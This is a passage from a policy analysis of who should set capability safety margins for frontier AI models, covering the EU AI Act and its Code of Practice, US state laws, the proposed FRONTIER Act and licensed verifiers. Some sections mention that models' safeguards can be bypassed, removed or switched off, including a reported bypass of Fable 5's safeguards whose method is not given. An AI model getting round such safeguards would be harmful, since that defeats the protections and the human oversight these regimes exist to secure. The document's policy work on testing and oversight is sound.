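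The Commission does this through a delegated act, a legal measure that changes or supplements specified parts of a law. It must first consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, has three months to object. Either can extend that period by another three months. The Commission's power lasts five years from 1 August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Elected bodies can therefore veto the number without having to write it.

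The Commission does not appear to have used the power. In June 2026 CSIS still gave the compute figure from the original 2024 act.

Article 51(3) would only partly suit a capability margin. The Commission could add a dangerous-capability benchmark and set the trigger score below the level that worries it. But a model that reached that score would take on all the systemic-risk obligations, whereas a margin may be meant to trigger only one duty, such as restricting access. Article 51(3) also ties changes to the state of the art and sets no deadline for the Commission to review the numbers. If testers found that their tests had been understating a model's score by 8 points rather than 4, the state of the art in training might not have changed, and the Commission would have to decide whether the discovery justified an amendment.

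### Whether an agency would have the staff

Judging an elicitation effort takes people who could do the work themselves, and developers compete for the same people. The FRONTIER Act would add a heavy workload by requiring the Under Secretary to complete rules on frameworks, on verifiers and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant, all within the same 180 days. The bill's first sections mention the office's creation only in the definitions, where a line has the Secretary of Commerce appoint its head. The sponsors' summary lists no appropriation and no special hiring power. Developers would pay fees, but only to cover the cost of registering them. The June 2026 draft that the bill grew from would have given CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it pay technical experts above the normal federal scale.

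Defenders of agency rules can reply that an agency can check the estimates behind a margin without repeating every test, provided it has enough expertise to assess them and enough access to find out whether the developer reported them honestly. Some of this already happens voluntarily. The developer Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it worked with the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations, which tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before release. The EU's AI Office can go further, because Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and demand access to them.

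This reply depends on the agency's funding. An underfunded office would probably copy the margins that developers already use, since it could not defend different ones in court. But EPA's record suggests that staffing is only part of the problem. EPA had scientists, laboratories and a standing committee of advisers, yet it took 30 years to revise the lead limit and did so only when a court set a deadline.

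### Whether it could measure anything without the developers

Measuring an elicitation gap usually requires the developer's cooperation, because thorough elicitation can involve fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards. Scientists don't need the owner's permission to measure the air near a smelter. Developers also invent many of the tests and know most about what their models can do. An agency might therefore base its margin on figures that the regulated companies produced with methods they chose. EPA showed the risk of this when it removed the tenfold factor for chlorpyrifos on the strength of a manufacturer's unpublished study.

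One answer is to put government testers inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act would do, so that an agency sees the raw results as well as the summary. An agency can also compare firms, which no single developer can do. Suppose five developers report elicitation gaps of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 9 points on similar tests. The agency can ask the developer with 9 what it did differently, and may learn that its testers looked harder. If so, the other four figures are too low, and the agency has grounds to widen those developers' margins. Comparison fails when every developer uses the same weak method, because all five figures will be too low. An agency needs some testing capacity of its own to catch that.

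Public comment helps less here than it does with air pollution. Academics and health groups can dispute EPA's reading of published studies, but they can say little about an elicitation gap unless the agency publishes how it was measured. Developers will often object that such details are trade secrets or would help attackers. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, would let competing licensed verifiers choose the methods. It argues that AI is hard to measure and moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules and leave them unchanged. An agency that revised its method every year would answer part of that criticism, but it would still be choosing one method for everybody.

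### Political discretion and the June 2026 restrictions

Officials with the power to revise a number can use it for political reasons. In 2008 EPA set the ozone limit at 75 parts per billion, although its scientific advisers had recommended 60 to 70. Under President Obama, EPA prepared to lower the limit, but in September 2011 he asked the agency to withdraw the plan, citing regulatory burdens during the economic recovery and a review already due in 2013. EPA lowered the limit to 70 in 2015.

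The US government's restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 raise the same worry more sharply. Fable 5 was on general release with safeguards, and Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for a limited group of users. On 12 June the government used export control powers to order Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic shut both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. Mondaq's legal guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, 2026).

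Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and concluded that the method had revealed only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. This account comes from the company the order affected. Outsiders could check little of what either side claimed, because there was no published threshold or margin to judge the claims against.

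Supporters of agency rules can argue that the episode involved a different kind of power. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute for such controls, exempts them from notice-and-comment requirements and from most judicial review under general administrative law. A capability margin set by regulation would come with a public proposal, a record of comments, written reasons and a right to sue. The FRONTIER Act would also tighten the rules for emergency action. According to the sponsors' summary, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and a final order would require that finding in writing. Orders would expire after 45 or 90 days, and the developer could demand a hearing where the government would have to justify the order. This would be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of such a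 risk, according to the summary. Officials might still be able to use export controls by citing a different national security reason.

Procedure offers less protection against a regulator that wants to do little. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry, as AP reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). An Under Secretary who shared that view could meet the 180-day deadline with a regulation that only asked developers to describe their margins. The D.C. Circuit could reject EPA's limit for fine particles because the Clean Air Act requires an "adequate margin", which let the judges ask whether EPA had explained one. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, contains no such phrase for a court to apply when reviewing weak framework requirements.

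## The case for codes and standards revised on a schedule

A legislature can also leave the size of the margin to a separate document that experts revise every year or two. The statute then contains only a broad duty, such as assessing and reducing severe risks. The detail goes into a code of practice drawn up under the law, or a technical standard that a standards body publishes once its members agree on it.

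Scheduled revision suits a margin that changes often. If new tools began to add 2 points a month instead of 1, for example, the next edition of a code could raise a 10-point margin to 16. The legislature would not have to vote, so opponents would get no chance to weaken the rest of the law at the same time.

Drafting a code also brings developers together with independent scientists and civil society groups. Developers know most about elicitation but have an interest in a narrow margin, so it helps that outsiders can question their estimates through several drafts. In notice-and-comment rulemaking, outsiders mostly react to a text the agency has already written. A developer that helped shape a code and chose to sign it probably has less reason to fight it in court.

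The EU has tried this for frontier AI. Standards bodies would normally have supplied the detail behind the AI Act's broad obligations, but according to the think tank interface, that can take years, so the EU filled the gap with a code developed in eleven months. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) records that thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025.

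### What the EU code requires

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, applies to models with systemic risk, the AI Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Measure 4.1, a developer that signs must define measurable tiers of model capability for each such risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk".

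The margin must take account of three kinds of uncertainty:

1. The source of the risk may change, for example because the model becomes more capable after the assessment.
2. The assessment may be wrong, because testers elicited too little or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
3. Safeguards may fail, because someone gets around them or switches them off.

The first two correspond to the monthly gain and the elicitation gap in the formula for a capability margin. The formula has no equivalent for the third, so the Code's margin is broader. The Code's margin also doesn't have to be measured in test points. A developer could try to satisfy part of the clause with stronger safeguards instead of a lower trigger score.

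The developer chooses the size of the margin. It describes and justifies its criteria in its framework, and before release it sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes the margins it used and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. A developer that set a tier at 70 on its own test and adopted a margin of 10 would have to explain the estimates behind the 10. A competitor with the same evidence could choose 5, and the AI Office would have to show that 5 was not appropriate.

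The Code is more demanding about the testing itself. Elicitation must be at least state of the art and match what the relevant misusers could achieve, much as Google DeepMind's researchers proposed. Developers must normally also use independent evaluators. If a developer searches but cannot find qualified ones, it must account for the extra uncertainty when judging whether the risk is acceptable, which should lead to a wider margin.

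The Code requires a developer to send an updated Model Report on its most capable models at least every six months, the same interval as in the worked example. The developer is excused if the model has not changed, if a more capable one will replace it within a month, or if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe. Regardless of this schedule, it must update the report when it has good reason to think its justification has been materially undermined, for instance by better testing methods. If outside researchers found that the real elicitation gap was 8 points instead of 4, the developer could not wait for the six-month date, but the Code only says that the update should follow within "a reasonable amount of time".

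The second timetable applies to the framework. Measure 1.3 requires the developer to assess it every 12 months after a model goes on the market, or earlier if there is reason to think it has become inadequate. The developer checks whether it has followed its procedures and whether they suit how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. It must then update the framework without undue delay, explain each change in a log, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it. A developer that cut its margin from 10 points to 5 would have to record the cut and give a reason. The public might never see either, because developers have to publish summaries only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risk, and can remove commercially sensitive information.

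### What a signature proves

According to the Code's opening objectives, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A developer could therefore follow every procedure and still break the law, for example if its margin proved plainly too small for the danger.

Signing the Code changes how the European Commission supervises a developer. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, it will focus its enforcement for developers who adhere to the Code on monitoring that adherence. The Commission also promised that, at the start, it would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

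The Commission endorsed the Code on 1 August 2025 in a non-binding opinion, which CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* summarises. It found that the Code adequately covers the Act's obligations. The Code has no formal performance indicators, but the Commission considered its reporting commitments adequate for now. The Commission therefore accepted a duty to explain the size of a margin instead of requiring the Code to fix one.

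### How the Code changes

In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the safety chapter, the experts who led the drafting proposed reviewing and updating the text at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that developers could plan. They would have allowed emergency updates with immediate effect only in very rare and exceptional cases. Between editions, the AI Office would publish guidance.

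The European Commission adopted part of this. In its FAQ, it commits the AI Office to reviewing the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by mid-2027. The office may also update the text in response to new technology, new risks or experience with the Act, propose a streamlined procedure, and issue guidance. The FAQ contains no emergency procedure, and the required review could leave the text unchanged.

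A new edition does not automatically bind the developers that signed the old one. The Commission will invite them to sign again, and the FAQ does not explain what happens to a developer that prefers the earlier text. If a 2027 edition introduced a numerical margin, the developers with the narrowest margins would have the most reason to refuse to sign.

Between editions, most of the work happens in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. On 17 July 2026 the taskforce discussed how data on the use of released models can be used in risk assessments, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. That could improve estimates of the monthly gain, since real use may reveal abilities that testers missed.

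The meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, provisions in a developer's framework for cases where it might proceed with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. Such a clause could let a developer abandon its margin when commercial pressure is greatest. The AI Office insisted that developers use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. The German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the office published its report on 3 August and attached strict conditions on evidence and procedure. CADE's account does not mention the size of margins.

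The European Commission has also published detailed readings of individual commitments. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how to interpret Commitment 8, on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. It combines legal analysis with best practice from other safety-critical industries and ends with a checklist. A similar report on Measure 4.1 could explain which margins count as appropriate and what evidence a developer needs for a narrow one, without a new edition of the Code or new signatures.

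### Giving a standard legal force

American law often makes private standards binding through incorporation by reference, in which a statute or regulation cites the standard instead of repeating its contents. Van Arsdale and Frazier (2023) explain in *Defining “Frontier AI”* that an agency must name a particular version in its regulation. If the standards body publishes a new edition, the regulation still refers to the old one until the agency amends it.

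Congress has more freedom, because a statute can adopt future versions of a standard directly. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines "drug" partly by reference to the United States Pharmacopoeia, a privately published reference book of medicines. When the publisher adds a substance, the legal definition expands without a vote in Congress.

In 2008 Congress made mandatory a toy safety standard written by ASTM International, a private standards body. Under the same law, a revision to the standard takes effect 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission, unless the commission finds within 90 days that the change does not improve safety.

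The table shows what would happen under each arrangement if a standards body or the drafters of a code widened a capability margin from 10 points to 16.

| Arrangement | Effect of the new edition | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation citing a fixed edition | The margin stays at 10 until the agency amends its rule | The agency, by doing nothing |
| Statute adopting later editions, as with the Pharmacopoeia | The margin becomes 16 when the edition takes effect | The legislature, by passing an act |
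| Statute requiring an agency to adopt revisions, as with toys | The margin becomes 16 after 180 days | The agency, by making a finding within 90 days |
| EU-style code of practice | The margin becomes 16 for developers that sign the new edition | Each developer, for itself, by not signing |

The toy-safety model would need a different test for blocking revisions if it were applied to capability margins. Under the existing test, the agency could block a cut from 10 points to 8, even if better elicitation justified it, because a narrower margin does not improve safety. Margins would therefore tend to widen. Automatic adoption also raises the question of how much lawmaking power a legislature may delegate to a private body.

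### Where technical standards stand

Incorporation by reference requires a standard to cite. No finished technical standard in Europe or the United States appears to specify how to elicit a frontier model's dangerous abilities or how large a margin to leave.

European work on AI standards is late even where the law depends on it. CEN and CENELEC, the main European standards bodies, develop harmonised standards, which firms can use to show that they comply with EU law. The AI Act relies on these for high-risk systems, such as AI used in employment or critical infrastructure. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* reports that a 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly to allow time for the standards. Frontier testing is newer, and its methods are less settled.

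For now, the Code partly serves as a standard. Its appendix on model evaluations requires results that other researchers can reproduce, sets out qualifications for test teams, and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. The AI Office has also held a workshop on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators and published a report on it, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Developers still have no common scale, because each defines its own tiers.

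A technical standard could specify the tasks and tools testers must use and the effort they must put in. Regulators could then compare elicitation gaps across companies, and a numerical margin would mean roughly the same thing for each. But models may become too capable for the specified tasks before a committee that meets every two years replaces them.

### Industry influence over the drafting

Large companies have advantages on any standards committee because they can pay employees to attend for years and they hold unpublished test results the committee needs. Civil society groups rarely have the staff or the results. Where a committee works by consensus, a company that wants a narrow margin may only need to hold out until the others give in.

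The EU reduced this risk by putting independent experts in charge of the text. Companies commented on it alongside everyone else. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) shows that working-group participants and observers could submit written feedback on that draft until 30 March 2025.

Companies still had leverage, because a voluntary code fails if the main developers refuse to sign it. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that, after publication, some members of the European Parliament complained that provisions had become weaker late in the process. These complaints do not prove that companies dictated the changes, since drafters may also cut provisions for legal reasons. The chairs mention "difficult trade-offs" and challenging legal constraints.

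The Taskforce is more concerning than the original drafting because its members are the signatories. The scientists and civil society groups that commented on the drafts don't take part in its discussions of how to apply the Code. The Code's glossary also defines "best practice" as what developers of these models accept as best, so if they all settled on a margin of 3 points, that would begin to look like best practice. But many of the Code's requirements call for the state of the art, which the glossary places beyond best practice, and the AI Office chairs the Taskforce, where it took a restrictive position on marginal-risk clauses, which give developers more room.

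### Slow consensus

The Code went through three drafts and missed its expected publication date of May 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Eleven months is quick for a document of this kind but long for a number that depends on testing techniques. If the monthly gain doubled soon after publication, a numerical margin could stay too narrow for most of a two-year cycle.

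The EU avoided this problem by not setting a number. A duty to choose an "appropriate" margin does not go out of date, because the developer must apply it to current evidence each time it assesses a model. The glossary reinforces this by tying "appropriate" to what achieves the purpose of the assessment, including methods beyond the state of the art. The Code can therefore be revised slowly without becoming outdated, but only because it lets the developer decide how large a margin is enough.

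### Developers that do not sign

A voluntary code cannot bind companies that stay out of it. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. All three have released open-weight models, the kind for which it is hardest to correct a margin that proves too narrow.

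Companies that do not sign the Code must still obey the AI Act. The European Commission expects them to show by other adequate means that they comply, such as a gap analysis comparing their measures with the Code's. They may also face more requests for information and access to their models. The Code's margin clause can therefore affect them indirectly, since a gap analysis would reveal if a company had no margin or used a different method.

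This influence is limited because a company outside the Code can argue that its safeguards make a margin unnecessary. The AI Office would then have to rely on the Act's broad duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, which does not mention margins.

### Whether a margin without a number binds

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that it has little power over and that are hard to compare. Developers decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, and she thinks the law does not require them to disclose these decisions as choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

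For margins, her point about comparison is stronger than her point about disclosure. Signatories already have to give the AI Office details of their margins and keep a record of the key decisions in their risk assessments. But if one company reports 10 points on its cyber test and another reports "one tier", the office has both companies' explanations but no common measure for comparing the margins.

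The AI Office can test the explanations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and request corrective measures. It sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release.

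A qualitative phrase can have force, as the Clean Air Act's "adequate margin of safety" did in the fine-particle case. But in that case EPA had published a number and its reasoning, which health groups could challenge in court. Under the Code, each developer sets its own margin and may keep the details confidential, so outsiders have much less to challenge.

The Code does set numbers elsewhere. It defines the outside attackers whom security measures must at least consider as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A code could therefore include a numerical margin too, and a common scale and agreed data on elicitation gaps would make one much easier to write. Until then, the meaning of "appropriate" depends on which margins the AI Office challenges, and it does not appear to have published a decision on any developer's margin.

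## The case for developers setting their own margins under disclosure and outside checks

Developers that sign the EU's code already choose their own margins and explain them to the AI Office. California, New York and Illinois also leave the choice to developers, but rely mainly on publication to check it. Supporters of this approach want whoever runs the tests to set the margin, provided others can see and judge the choice.

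### Speed and fit

A developer's staff see elicitation results before anyone else. Suppose the capability threshold is 70, and a developer estimates its elicitation gap at 4 points and sets its margin at 10. Its engineers then find that new scaffolding raises the model's score 9 points above the official test result. The gap is now known to be at least 9 points. Adding 6 points for the six months until the retest, the margin should be at least 15, and the trigger score should fall from 60 to 55. The developer could adopt the new figure that week, before releasing its next model. An agency would first have to learn of the result, then propose a rule and take comments on it.

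A developer can also use a different margin for each risk. Suppose new tools add 2 points a month to a model's cyber ability but only half a point to its ability in biology. With a gap of 4 points and a retest every six months, the margins would be 16 points for cyber and 7 for biology. A single margin of 10 would be too narrow for cyber and too wide for biology. An agency could write a rule for each risk, but it would have to revise the rules whenever a rate changed.

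Flexible margins can also reward good testing. Under one fixed margin, a careful tester can take on a duty that a careless one escapes. If a developer may narrow its margin when it finds more of a model's ability, thorough testing raises the score at which the duty applies. But a developer can get the same benefit by merely claiming a smaller gap, and it can narrow its margin in a week, just before a launch. The argument therefore depends on outsiders being able to tell whether an estimate is honest.

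John Bailey defends the state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market think tank AEI. He considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

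### What the state laws make developers publish

SB 53 created the publication duties in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including its thresholds, its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and what prompts it to update the framework. The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

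Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Large developers' reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and how far outside evaluators took part. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer whose model scored 58 against a trigger of 60 could probably report that the model had stayed below the threshold without giving either number. Developers may also redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger security or public safety, but must describe what they removed and why. An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach".

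New York's version, from the New York State Senate, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same topics. Its section 1429 also lets the new office in the Department of Financial Services consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The section's examples are providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office, but the list is open-ended. Of the three state laws, New York's offers the clearest way to make developers state their margins without new legislation.

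Illinois passed SB 315 by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish frameworks and undergo annual independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine lists risk thresholds among the frameworks' ten topics. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audits as part of a wider move from transparency to verification.

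None of the three laws appears to require a stated capability margin. A developer could set a threshold of 70, subtract nothing for capability its tests missed, describe that method accurately and still comply. The penalties for breaking a published framework also give developers a reason to promise less in it, since a specific commitment like "we subtract 10 points" is much easier to break than "we allow for uncertainty as appropriate".

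### How Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have expressed margins

None of these three developers has published a margin as a number of test points. Their early policies instead set testing intervals, measured partly in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. A model trained with the same computation but algorithms twice as efficient counts as having used twice as much.

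| Developer | Early approach | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months | 2024: reassess after a fourfold increase or six months of accumulated improvements. 2026: a rewritten policy built on periodic Risk Reports |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: aim to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning progress | 2025: an "alert threshold" that warns that a model may reach a critical level before the next test |
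| OpenAI | 2023: test whenever effective compute more than doubles | 2025: "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, which suggest that a model may have reached a dangerous level |

A testing interval implies a minimum margin. A developer that retests after every fourfold increase in effective compute must set its trigger score low enough that a model just below it cannot cross the capability threshold before the next test. If each doubling added 3 points, an invented figure, the minimum margin would be 3 points for OpenAI's twofold interval, 6 for a fourfold interval and nearly 8 for a sixfold interval, which is about 2.6 doublings. The developer would then have to add allowances for its elicitation gap and for gains from better tools. The three companies' early policies thus implied noticeably different margins, even before accounting for differences between their models.

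Google DeepMind's alert threshold comes closest to a trigger score. The company runs "early warning evaluations" and sets the alert low enough to leave time before a model reaches a critical level of capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks in 2025, although Google judged that the model had not reached the critical level. Google said later versions might reach it within months and that it was preparing mitigations. A margin is meant to work like this, but Google chose both the alert level and the test, and could have chosen others.

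Anthropic and OpenAI have sometimes acted early without a numerical trigger. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with dangerous weapons. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. Both companies treated uncertainty as a reason to require safeguards before release. However, a rule that applies whenever a developer "cannot rule out" a capability has a margin of unknown size, because the size depends on how much evidence the developer demands before it declares a model safe. Outsiders cannot compare that standard across companies.

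### The December 2025 scores

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the published frameworks of twelve companies. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each company on every criterion and gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

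Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%. This figure gives some support to disclosure. Because companies publish their frameworks, an outsider can show that a competitor already makes a commitment that another company calls impractical.

The assessment covers thresholds under risk analysis and evaluation, where its benchmark requires them to include safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. The median score in this part was 17%. Combining the best practices of all twelve companies gave only 39%, the lowest of the four parts, compared with 75% for risk governance. One possible reason, according to the researchers, is that companies can copy governance from other industries, while some methods of analysing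 frontier AI risk do not exist yet. If so, an agency that set margins itself could not get good ones just by requiring the best current practice.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Without a stated tolerance, an outsider who knows that a company uses a 10-point margin cannot tell whether that is enough.

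The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more or less carefully than its framework promises. The researchers say they scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and that scoring involved judgement. They also accept that low scores may be natural, because they compared an industry a few years old with ones that have decades of practice. But the study is directly relevant to the state laws, which rely on the same documents. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks currently work better as tools for companies' own learning than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account.

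### Changed commitments

The same study found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and that outsiders could not easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat when a company published no record of its changes and the reasons for them.

Anthropic said it lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in 2024 because the shorter schedule would have pushed its teams to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. That is reasonable, but if scores rise 1 point a month, the longer interval adds 3 points to the required margin. The change was therefore safe only if better testing reduced that margin by as much or the company lowered its trigger scores. In its 2024 policy, the company also asked staff to forecast how far test results might rise before the next round.

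In April 2025, OpenAI added a marginal-risk clause to its framework to cover unsafe releases by competitors. The clause's conditions include a public acknowledgement and a judgement that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticised OpenAI for also dropping a commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models in some cases and leaving this off its list of changes. Testing with less fine-tuning would call for a wider margin.

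The most disputed revision is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Critics saw this as Anthropic dropping its central promise when it became hard to keep. The newsletter Transformer titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

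Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It also said that its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, because models had come close to them and the available tests could not show whether they had crossed. A capability margin is meant to cover such uncertain scores by applying the duty anyway, but it does not remove the disadvantage to a company whose competitors have no such duty.

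The revision also shows that a developer controls more than the size of its margin. A company can keep its margin at 10 points but change what happens to a model that scores 60. The margin matters a great deal if the response is a pause, but if the response is a published report, margins of 10 and 3 may lead to much the same outcome.

SB 53 was in force by then, but it lets a developer weaken a commitment if it publishes and justifies the change. The law may not have covered the Responsible Scaling Policy at all, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described the policy as voluntary. A margin that appears only in a voluntary policy has much less legal force than one in the compliance framework, although a false statement about it could still break the law.

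### Licensed verifiers

Readers of a published framework can criticise a margin, but they cannot run the developer's tests. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a way to fill this gap in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that legislatures and agencies lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into technical rules, and that self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must buy services from one of these regulators. The regulators compete on method, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fails to deliver those outcomes.

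For capability margins, the government might require that at most a small share of models exceed a capability threshold without safeguards before their next test. One private regulator might meet that target by requiring wide margins and another by testing every month. Neither the legislature nor the agency would have to choose a specific margin, such as 10 points. The scheme would regulate Clark's own company, which is a reason to look closely at how strict the private regulators would be.

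The FRONTIER Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would create a version of this for developers above its highest revenue and spending limits. Each would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation, or IVO. Licence applicants would submit a plan setting out their benchmarks and methods, their staff's qualifications and how they would keep their methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was adequate.

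The IVO would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and would have to disclose any limit on that access. It would judge whether the developer's framework and practices are adequate, so it could find a 5-point margin too narrow and recommend 12 points.

The bill also covers new information that emerges between reports. If it led an IVO to conclude that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the IVO would have to report this within seven days. The developer would then have seven days to respond, and the IVO another seven to say whether the response was adequate. A discovery that the elicitation gap was 9 points rather than 4 could therefore reach the Under Secretary as a formal dispute in about three weeks. The EU's code calls only for an update within a reasonable time.

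An IVO would lose its licence if technological change made its methods obsolete, or if models it had verified fell short of the required standard. In the second case, it would keep its licence if it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, but been ignored. This exception gives an IVO a reason to report problems in writing.

A developer could still decline a recommendation. The bill's penalties for the largest developers cover failures to retain an IVO, give it access, respond to its reports and publish them. They don't directly cover refusing to widen a margin, although the Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The first report could also arrive about two years or longer after enactment. The licensing rules are due 180 days after enactment, applications would take time to process, developers have up to a year after the first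 licence to hire an IVO, and the first report could take six months more.

California has enacted a milder law. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for designating IVOs. Developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a voluntary and flexible framework. A developer might still hire one because an audit under the state's standards would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sued over harm from its model.

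The legislature narrowed the bill before passing it. The bill's source was Fathom, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). A version analysed by the California State Assembly would have created a commission to write minimum standards and advanced safety standards for auditors to apply. The final law has no commission and instead requires the agency to identify existing standards, consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and revise its criteria as technology changes.

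Outside checks differ most in the question they put to the auditor.

| Check | Compulsory? | What the auditor judges | Could it fault a margin of 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 audit | Yes, yearly from 2028 | Whether the developer complies | Probably only if the framework promised a wider margin |
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Yes, yearly, if enacted | Whether the developer followed its own framework | Only if the framework promised a wider margin |
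| FRONTIER Act IVO assessment | Yes, at least every six months, for the largest developers, if enacted | Whether the framework and practices are adequate | Yes |
| California SB 813 | No | Depends on the audit the developer orders | Only if the developer orders an audit that covers it |

### Would developers choose lenient verifiers?

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would choose its IVO, and IVOs would use different methods. Suppose one IVO believes that a certain kind of test misses 8 points and another believes it misses 3. With a six-month retest and gains of 1 point a month, the first would want a margin of 14 and the second a margin of 9. If the threshold were 70, the duty would apply from a score of 56 under the first IVO and 61 under the second. A developer whose model scored 58 could therefore avoid the duty by hiring the second. The market would favour the IVO with the lower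 estimate even if both held their views honestly.

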